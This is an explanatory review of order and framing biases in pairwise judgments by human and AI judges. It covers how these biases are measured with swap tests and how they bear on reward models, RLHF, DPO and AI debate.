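# Order and framing biases in pairwise judgments, and their effects on reward models, trained policies and AI debate

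## What is a pairwise judgment, and how can order or framing bias it?

A pairwise judgment is a verdict on which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The judge can be a person or a language model. AI developers collect thousands of these judgments to rank models and train new ones. The format is popular because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

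Ideally, the verdict would depend only on the question and the two responses, but order and framing can also affect it. Order bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second (much of the literature calls this position bias). Framing bias is a change in the verdict caused by the wording or layout of the question, the criteria or the arguments, with the substance unchanged. Since the verdicts are used in training, either bias could affect a model's behaviour.

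### From one verdict to a trained model

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example a pair of responses to a prompt asking for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One response is just "5050". The other shows the working, (1 + 100) × 100 / 2 = 5050. Suppose the judge picks the one with the working.

That verdict becomes one row in a preference dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The row doesn't record which response the judge read first. Developers then train a reward model on these rows. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a numerical score, and training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores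 them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train the InstructGPT models, hiring about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels contained considerable disagreement, however much of it was due to order. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches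 a model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge in the RLHF pipeline with a language model, mainly to save money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as substituting an AI's probability of preferring one response for a human's. Order bias came up early in this work. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) thanks a colleague in its acknowledgements for "bringing the problem of position bias in LLMs to our attention". Some developers also use a language model as a pairwise judge during training itself. The judge reads both responses in one prompt and its verdict serves as the reward, so the order of the responses can affect the reward directly. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it can pick up order effects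 only from its training labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy can learn from the same three-entry rows with a simple classification loss. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model.

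Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 for questions too hard for a judge to settle alone. Two copies of a model argue for competing answers, taking turns for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks a winner, and the rewards are zero-sum. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. The judge still chooses between two answers, but order can bias that choice in more ways, through who speaks first, who speaks last and which answer is labeled "A".

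### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

To turn verdicts into scores, developers need some account of how scores produce verdicts. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^s gives the version that reward models use:

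P(i beats j) = sigmoid(s_i − s_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In words, every response to a prompt has a single quality score, and the verdict is a noisy reading of the quality gap, the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The reward model's training loss for one row is −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

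The model allows for some inconsistency. If the gap is 1, the weaker response should win 27% of the time, and fitting the model uses that frequency to estimate the gap. But the formula gives the same probability whichever response the judge reads first. Statisticians can add a term for order, but the usual reward-model loss does not have one.

### The swap test

The basic check for order bias is to show the judge each pair once in each order. If the judge prefers a different response after the swap, that is a flip. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early paper to use this test on language-model judges. It reported how often each judge was consistent, how often it favored the first response, and how often it favored the second.

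Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| What the judge names across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response both times | 70 |
| Whichever response comes first | 24 |
| Whichever response comes second | 6 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, which here is (24 + 6) / 100, or 30%. Of those 30 flips, 24 (80%) favor the first position. The first figure measures how often order matters, and the second measures which position it favors. Most metrics in the literature measure one or the other.

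Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. Here it is 70%, which is 100% minus the flip rate.

Preference fairness, a measure from Shi and colleagues, shows which position the judge favors. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first response, through 0, when it favors neither position, to +1, when it always picks the second. Their raw score multiplies the number of second-position flips by their share of all flips, then subtracts the same product for first-position flips. This simplifies to second-position flips minus first-position flips. In the example, the raw score is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = 6 − 24 = −18. Dividing by 100, the largest value possible on 100 pairs, gives −0.18.

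*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses a third measure, the distance between one half and the share of all verdicts that go to the first position. Of the 200 verdicts in the example, the first position gets 70 from the 70 consistent pairs and 48 from the 24 first-position flips, so its share is 118 / 200 = 59% and the bias is 0.09. This 0.09 and the 30% flip rate describe the same judge, but a reader who saw them in separate papers could easily conclude that one judge was far better than the other.

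A judge whose 30 flips split 15 and 15 would have the same flip rate, but its preference fairness and its bias on Norman and colleagues' measure would both be 0. Real judges can also favor the second option, unlike the invented judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of news summaries in both orders and found that it chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 cases, and whichever came first both times in 27.

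Passing the swap test does not make a judge right. One that always picks the longer response never flips at all.

### Telling bias from randomness

A flip can also happen by chance. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Some variation remains even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran identical comparisons ten times at temperature zero on a cloud platform, and about 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's individual verdicts changed between runs. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs after a swap, even though it had no order bias.

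Repeating the same order as well as swapping it helps separate order bias from randomness. Shi and colleagues define repetition stability as the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict, averaged over all questions. If a judge names the first response in four runs out of five, its stability on that question is 0.8. They found that Claude 3 Opus had a stability of 0.95 over three runs on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, which means that two identical runs disagreed about 10% of the time. After a swap, its verdict changed on 30% of pairs, so randomness of that size cannot account for all the flips.

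A little algebra shows how much is left over. Let a be the probability that the judge picks response X when X comes first, and b the probability that it picks X when X comes second. If separate runs are independent:

- the chance of a flip after a swap is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b
- the chance that two runs in the same order disagree, averaged over the two orders, is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)
- the first minus the second is (a − b)²

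The flip rate exceeds the rate of ordinary disagreement by exactly the square of the order effect. If a judge picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 60% when it comes second (a = 0.9, b = 0.6), its choice flips 42% of the time when the order is swapped. But it would also disagree with itself 33% of the time if the order stayed the same. Most of its flips are therefore noise, even though moving X to second place lowers X's chance of being picked by 30 percentage points. A raw flip rate can thus overstate the bias, while a small excess over ordinary disagreement can result from a substantial bias.

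Flips that mostly favour one position also suggest order bias, and checking for this doesn't require repeated runs. Noise alone would split the flips about evenly. In the invented example, if both positions were equally likely, 24 or more of the 30 flips would favour the first less than once in a thousand tries, so that judge almost certainly has an order bias. An even split doesn't rule out order bias, because a judge might favour the first response on coding questions and the second on essays, and the two would cancel in the total. Repeated runs would still reveal the effect.

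When a judge sees each order only once, its flip rate can establish positional bias only if the rate is too high for noise alone to explain. A judge that ignores order flips at most half the time when it must name a winner, and at most two-thirds of the time when it may also call a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats all inconsistency after a swap as positional bias. Its 76.2% rate for Llama 3 8B exceeds both limits, but its 25.3% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could in principle be noise, bias or a mixture.

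Repeating a comparison without swapping the order of the responses doesn't reveal order bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would agree with itself every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs (0.992) and the largest order bias (0.192).

Papers also differ in what they mean by "flip rate." *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses it for the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, with the order of the responses shuffled between runs, so it mixes randomness with order bias by design. Below, flip rate means the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the responses are swapped.

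### Order bias and framing bias

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can illustrate both biases. For order bias, suppose a judge reads the bare answer "5050" first and a worked solution second, and picks the worked solution. When the same two answers are swapped, the judge picks the second again, which is now the bare "5050", even though only the positions have changed.

Framing bias occurs when the wording of the question distorts the judgment. For example, a judge might pick the worked solution when asked which response is better, then pick it again when asked which is worse. These verdicts contradict each other, and order can't be the cause if the responses were in the same positions both times.

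In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately. They call a judge commutative if its verdict stays the same when the options are swapped, and negation invariant if its verdict reverses correctly when the question is negated. The two properties did not go together in the older models they tested. When judging how coherent summaries were, Llama 3 8B kept the same verdict after the swap on 76% of pairs but reversed it correctly for the negated question on only 49%. Llama 2 13B showed the opposite pattern, with 59% and 84%. A good score on the swap test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is consistent under rewording.

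An experiment can separate the effects of order, wording and randomness by varying each in turn. *Language Model Council* (2024) did roughly this by having each judge compare each pair 20 times, five with the original prompt and five with a trivially reworded one, then the same ten with the responses swapped. Variation among five identical runs is randomness, a shift between the two orders points to order bias, and a shift between the two wordings points to framing bias. Wording is harder to test fully because a tester can try both orders of a pair but not every paraphrase of a question, and no paraphrase is obviously neutral enough to serve as a baseline.

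## How strongly does order sway human and AI judges, and why?

AI judges change their verdict on 7% to nearly 80% of pairs when the two responses swap places, depending on the model and the pairs. People seem less swayed by order, but there is less evidence on them and it is harder to interpret. Much of the variation reflects how close the two responses are in quality.

### AI judges

An early result suggested that order bias might mostly affect small models. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reported that the largest of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model picked the same position in both orders 18% of the time, compared with 21% for the middle one and 56% for the smallest.

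Shi and colleagues then tested 15 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They collected over 150,000 judgments. Each pair contained an answer from one of about 40 models and an answer from a fixed opponent, which was Vicuna 13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. Every judge saw every pair in both orders. Judges had to name a winner on MT-Bench but could call a tie on DevBench.

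On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flipped least, each on 18% of pairs, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro flipped most, each on 43%. The range on DevBench was wider, from 11% for Llama 3.3 70B to 77% for Claude 3 Haiku. That range excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed to give a usable verdict 96% of the time. The DevBench rates include pairs on which the judge named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

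The direction of the bias also varied. On the preference fairness scale, where negative numbers mean a lean towards the first response, GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, a lean towards the second response. A developer who measured a judge's lean on one task and subtracted it on another could therefore make the bias worse.

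More recent models still often change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. SAGE, the test suite in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, began with a check of three light models on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of them, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. The main test covered 13 judges, including stronger ones. When both answers came from the same model, and so were usually close in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 44%. These rates include random flips and changes to or from a tie.

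Long responses can be even harder to judge consistently. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of texts in both orders. The creative texts averaged about 3,500 tokens (word fragments) and the medical reviews about 4,800. GPT-5.2 picked the same position both times on 46.0% of the creative pairs and 55.6% of the medical ones. Kimi K2.6 had much lower rates, 10.6% and 23.3%, while GPT-4o-mini reached 78.7% on creative writing. Every judge ran at temperature zero, so randomness probably explains only a small part of these rates. The paper doesn't report which position each judge favored.

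A low flip rate did not make a judge accurate here either. Kimi K2.6 agreed with the human preference on 56% of the creative comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on 58%, even though it picked the same position in both orders on 62.0% of the pairs.

*BayesJudge* measures more clearly how strongly a judge favors one position. It fits a model in which each judge has one order coefficient, β, and each pair has its own quality gap. Coming first adds 2β to a response's log-odds of winning and coming second subtracts 2β, so a negative β means the judge favors the second response. If two responses are equally good, and ties are set aside, the second wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2β)).

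The estimates for three judges of news summaries, all at temperature zero, were far apart:

| Judge | β | Chance that the second of two equal summaries wins | First chosen both times | Second chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

The last two columns are counts from a sample of 1,000 pairs. On most of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second. *BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek V4 Flash as effectively unaffected by position because the uncertainty range for its β includes zero. This slightly understates the evidence for a lean, since a judge without one would produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38 less than 1% of the time.

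### Human judges

In the largest human datasets, annotators saw each pair in only one order, so the data show which position won more often but not how often reversing the order would change a person's verdict. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The average of the three most similar verdicts favored Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 in 36.5%, and neither in the remaining 22% or so.

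With about 7,100 decided pairs, Response 2's lead of 5.1 percentage points is too large to be chance. Most of the lead came from mild verdicts, with Response 2 rated "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

Wang and colleagues suggested two explanations. Annotators may have a recency bias, so that the response they read last makes a stronger impression. Or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, in which case the annotators were right to prefer it.

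Before choosing a winner, annotators scored each response for helpfulness. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. Response 2 may have been better more often, but recency bias could also explain the gap, because annotators had both responses in front of them when they gave the scores.

Let q be the lead that Response 2 would have on quality alone, and let o be the lead that a response gains from being shown second. If the two effects are additive, the data show only that q + o = 5.1. This lead could come entirely from quality (q = 5.1, o = 0) or entirely from recency (q = 0, o = 5.1). Response 2 could also have been much better while annotators favored the first position (q = 8.1, o = −3). *BayesJudge* proves in general that, with only one order, any increase in the assumed quality gap can be offset by an equal decrease in the assumed order bias.

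Swapping the responses supplies a second equation. The better response moves to first place while the order effect stays where it was, so the second position now leads by o − q:

- If it still leads by 5.1 points, the whole effect is due to order.
- If it trails by 5.1 points, the whole effect is due to quality.
- If it leads by 1.1 points, order accounts for 3.1 points and quality for 2.0.

The researchers would need to randomly assign annotators to an order, since otherwise a difference between two groups of annotators could look like an effect of order. In a new dataset, they could randomize which response goes first in each pair. Stronger models would then appear in both positions about equally often, and any lead for one position beyond chance would be due to order. Adjusting the existing data for which model wrote each response would help, but it would work only if the stronger models'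 better answers did not also happen to be in second place.

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), shows opposite leans in different task categories, which nearly cancel out overall. It contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. On a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), the average preference was −0.003. Coding pairs averaged −0.128, towards Response 1, while the averages for general questions, science and technology questions and non-English conversations were between +0.023 and +0.042, towards Response 2.

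The preference for Response 1 on code is small, but across 8,857 pairs it is far too large to be chance. A general human recency bias can't explain it, since that would favor Response 2. Programmers may judge differently from other annotators, or stronger coding models may have been shown first more often. Uneven placement of the models could also cancel out an order bias, so an average preference near zero doesn't rule one out.

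Two smaller studies did swap the order for people. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) sampled 750 pairs of answers for human annotators and reported an order bias of 20% for people and 32% for Vicuna 13B. These figures cover only the direction in which each was more biased, so the full flip rate for people could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

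Someone who chose at random would pick the first response both times on about 25% of pairs, so 20% is not in itself evidence of order bias. GPT-4's figure was lower, at 17%, and it chose the second response both times on 6% of its pairs. The study therefore supports the claim that people were steadier than many models of 2023, but not that they were steadier than the best one.

In the SAGE study, 20 graduate students judged pairs of answers to 50 of the study's questions. Different students saw the two orders of each pair, so that memory wouldn't affect the results. Their verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Order may have had little to do with the 33.2%, because ordinary disagreements between students also counted as inconsistencies. For comparison, OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time.

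Wang and colleagues called the 5.1-point lead among their human judges small compared with the 25% to 75% position bias of AI judges in earlier work. Those AI figures are based on how often a judge is inconsistent, whereas opposite biases cancel in a lead, so it is fairer to compare leads. In the *BayesJudge* counts, the second position led by about 79 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 25 for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The human lead is well below the first two and slightly above the third, although the tasks differ and part of the human lead may reflect differences in quality.

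### Close pairs flip more often

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one response was clearly better, and that consistency was only very weakly related to the length of the prompt or the responses. But their measure of the quality gap exaggerates how strongly the gap is related to consistency. They calculated each model's win rate against its opponent from the judge's verdicts, counting every inconsistent pair as half a win, and used its distance from 50% as the gap. If a judge is inconsistent on 40% of a model's pairs, those pairs add 20 points to the win rate, which must then fall between 20% and 80%. Frequent inconsistency therefore makes the gap look small even when it is large.

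SAGE avoids this circularity by controlling who writes the answers. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, which form 15 pairs. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Scores from a separate reward model confirmed that the hard answers were closer in quality, and human experts took 42% longer to compare them than the easy ones.

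All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard pairs:

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 40% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 46% |

The style of Gemini's answers doesn't seem to be responsible. When the researchers retested one judge, Qwen3 4B, on hard answers written by a Qwen model instead, its rate barely changed (38.8% against 38.6%). There were exceptions within subjects, though, such as Claude 3 Haiku being more consistent on the hard mathematics pairs than on the easy ones.

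A judge can flip more on close pairs without being any more biased on them. Suppose that coming first always adds 1 to a response's log-odds and coming second always subtracts 1. Adding this to the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better response a sigmoid(gap + 1) chance of winning when it comes first and a sigmoid(gap − 1) chance when it comes second:

| Quality gap | Better response wins when first | Better response wins when second | Flip rate |
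|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 29% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% |

When the gap is 0, neither response is better, so the first row applies to either one. The order bias is the same in every row, but it is less likely to change the verdict when the gap is large. Random flips also become more common as the gap shrinks, so some of the increase in SAGE is probably noise.

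This matters for training because developers often ask a judge to compare several responses from the same policy, and those pairs resemble SAGE's hard version more than its easy one.

### Why flip rates from different datasets cannot be ranked

The flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge. In the table above, a judge with a fixed bias would flip on 13% of lopsided pairs and 61% of evenly matched ones.

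Real judges vary just as much. These are the published rates for GPT-4o-mini:

| Pairs | Rate | Changes to or from a tie count? |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, easy | 16% | Yes |
| News summaries (*BayesJudge*) | 30% | No |
| Medical reviews (Chen and colleagues) | 49% | No |
| SAGE, hard | 50% | Yes |
| Creative writing (Chen and colleagues) | 79% | No |

DeepSeek V4 Flash varies even more. It picked the same position twice on about 11% of the news summaries and 62% of the creative texts.

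The counting rules also differ. A judge allowed to call a tie can do so on close pairs instead of picking a side, and a tie in both orders counts as consistent. When the judge calls a tie in only one order, SAGE counts the pair as inconsistent, but Chen and colleagues do not. Prompts and temperature settings vary between studies too.

Judges can rank differently on order bias from one dataset to the next. GPT-4o-mini had a much higher order-bias rate than GPT-5.2 on creative writing (78.7% against 46.0%) but a lower one on medical reviews (48.9% against 55.6%). The medical reversal may be due to chance, because that test seems to have had only about 90 pairs and the difference amounts to about six of them. A fair ranking requires testing every judge on the same pairs, with the same prompt and counting rules, and it applies only to similar pairs.

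### Attachment to labels

Order bias can change the verdict more easily when two responses are close in quality, but that closeness doesn't explain why a judge favors one position. One possible cause is the label. Many prompts call the first response "A" and the second "B", and ask the judge to answer with a letter. A model that tends to write "A" for reasons unrelated to the responses would then appear to favor the first position. The method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* could have the same problem, because it takes the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2".

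The best-known evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the models preferred certain options mainly because of their letters. The models gave some letters extra probability before taking the content into account. Letters may matter less to a judge comparing two long responses than to a model choosing among short exam answers.

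The standard swap test can't show whether a judge favors the first position or the letter "A", because the first response is labeled "A" in both orders. Separating the two biases takes four prompts per pair, which combine both orders of the responses with both assignments of the letters. A judge biased by the label keeps choosing "A" wherever it appears, while one biased by position keeps choosing the first response whatever its letter.

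The names given to the responses can affect order bias, as letters can. Koo and colleagues normally called the two responses "System Star" and "System Square". When they used the names of real models instead, the share of pairs on which GPT-4 chose the first response in both orders rose from 17% to 46%, and the share on which it chose the second in both orders rose from 6% to 33%. Real names carry reputations, so this is not a clean test of labels, but it suggests that order bias depends partly on what the prompt calls the responses.

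### Attention and position encoding

A second explanation lies in how language models process text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which build up a representation of each token by taking in information from other tokens, a process called attention. In a common design, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(q_i · R(i − j) k_j / √d) if j ≤ i, and zero otherwise

Here q_i and k_j are lists of numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, d is the length of each list, and R(i − j) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Order affects this formula in two places.

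The first is the condition j ≤ i, known as causal attention, which means that each token's representation can depend only on that token and those before it. The model therefore processes the second response using information about the first, but processes the first without any information about the second. Swapping the responses changes which one the model processes with information about the other.

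The second cause is rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The response shown second is closer to the point where the judge writes its verdict.

Ziqi Wang, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (ICLR 2025) by removing both sources of order. They found that causal attention generally favors distant text, while position encoding favors nearby text. If the balance between the two varies from model to model, it could help explain why some judges lean towards the first response and others towards the second, though the *BayesJudge* and Shi studies did not test this.

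Their method, PINE (short for position-invariant inference), changes how an existing model runs and needs no retraining. Inside each response, the words keep their normal order. Between the responses, PINE makes two changes:

1. It lets each response attend to the other, so that neither is processed without the other in view.
2. It ignores the order of the responses in the prompt when assigning positions. It ranks them by the model's own attention values instead, and this ranking is the same whichever response came first.

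The model then carries out the same computation for both orders, so the bias must disappear along with its proposed causes. The experiments also provide evidence that the order information had been making judgments less accurate. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges must pick the better of two responses, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. If order had only been breaking ties between equally good responses, removing it would not have helped this much.

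PINE shows how order affects the verdict, but not why training leaves one model with a strong order bias and another with almost none. Nearly all the judges above use causal attention and position encoding, including those that rarely flip, so these mechanisms make order bias possible but don't determine its size. PINE also doesn't remove bias toward particular labels. If the first response is always labeled "A", swapping the responses also swaps their labels, and the model can still react to that. Because PINE needs access to a model's internals, Shi and colleagues consider methods of this kind impractical for closed models, which include many of the most widely used judges.

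## How does the wording of the task change which response is preferred?

People answer differently when a survey asks whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when it asks whether the government should "allow" them, although anyone who would forbid them should also refuse to allow them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, use this example to introduce a similar problem in AI training data, since people who label data are in effect answering a survey. Survey research has also found that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and "Which response is better?" is often a matter of opinion.

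### Human labelers

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to one of five task layouts and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All five groups read the same definitions and labeled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labeling each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
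| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, people applied each label less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired by then.

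The researchers then used BERT, a small language model, to train a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, and tested every set on labels pooled from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2% for the single-screen classifiers and 79.2% to 80.2% for the others.

The predictions differed more than these accuracies suggest. On offensive language, the single-screen classifiers agreed with the others at 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The other four layouts' classifiers agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. The layout therefore changed what the classifiers learned. Classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, which suggests that the single-screen labels were noisier and not just stricter.

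These classifiers judged one tweet at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much a similar change would affect a reward model trained on comparisons.

### AI labelers

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same tweets to seven language models. They kept the definitions and basic instructions fixed and varied three other features of the task:

- whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language separately or together, and in which order
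- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

This gave 12 designs, and each model ran each design three times. Runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median of 0.91 on a similar agreement scale. The median fell to 0.76 between different designs. Most of this drop is due to the design, because the 0.76 is based on the majority label from three runs, which removes some of the randomness.

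Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Both the model and the design contributed to that range. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. For hate speech, the same change raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so a correction that works for one model could make another model's labels worse.

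Testing a layout on people doesn't reveal how it will affect a model. Asking the question about offensive language together with another question lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 percentage points. The same layout raised the share that models labeled offensive by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first.

Similar effects occur when a model scores responses against a rubric (a list of criteria, or of descriptions for each score). Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) rearranged the five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost none.

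Reordering the criteria, such as coherence and fluency, also changed the average score on one criterion by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Changing the order of the score descriptions can affect which response wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, first using scores from the usual order and then using scores averaged over ten orders. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these differences may come from breaking ties, because a judge using one order gives whole-number scores, and averaging over ten orders can separate candidates that had the same score.

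Individual words can also influence the answer, even when the question has a correct one. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 arithmetic problems about two people, for example about how much each spent. The model had to say whether the second person's total was "more" than, "less" than or "equal" to the first's. Each problem had 14 versions, some neutral and some containing one of those three words as a cue. For each answer, the researchers measured how often a model gave it when it was wrong:

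error rate towards "more" = wrong answers of "more" / problems where "more" is not correct

Most of the six models, which date from 2025 or earlier, made more errors in the direction of a cue word when the prompt included one. They rarely answered "equal" wrongly without a cue, but with "equal" in the prompt, the rate of this error reached 94% in one case. The larger models were generally less affected.

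Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception. When the prompt ended with a hint containing "less", its error rate towards "more" was 58%, compared with 25% for a hint containing "more" and 46% with no hint. This may be because the hints described the first person (for example, "Person A often spends more"), while the answer described the second. If Person A often spends less, Person B presumably spends more, so Claude may have been following the hint's meaning. Such hints add misleading information, so they don't test wording alone.

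Asking the models to reason step by step brought most error rates below 30%. Some of the remaining errors were in how the models reported their answers. In one format, models often solved the problem correctly but stated the result using the cue word. For example, a model might correctly conclude that Person A spent less than Person B, but its answer was scored as "less" when the correct label was "more".

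### Rating each response or choosing between them

A developer can ask a judge to rate each response separately or to choose the better of the two. Ideally, the chosen response would also get the higher rating, but the two methods often give different results.

The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, but could not declare a tie when choosing between two responses. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Both judgments can be right, because two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better. In the researchers' early experiments, preferences inferred from ratings were relatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry reward models, and they suspected this was because the ratings missed such small differences.

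Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, allowed ties in both methods. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. Converting the ratings into preferences gives these results:

| Ratings and choices | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same result | 41% | 42% |
| Differed because only one was a tie | 45% | 49% |
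| Favored opposite responses | 14% | 9% |

The two methods therefore disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. Some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's ties came from order bias, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed after the responses were swapped. The human figures also include ordinary disagreement between annotators.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When people compared the selected responses with a reference model's answers, the choice-trained reward model's selections won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model's won 39.2%, while randomly selected responses won 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models improved the win rate by similar amounts, 4.3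 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained one. A developer who trained and evaluated only with choices would have concluded that training on choices was clearly better.

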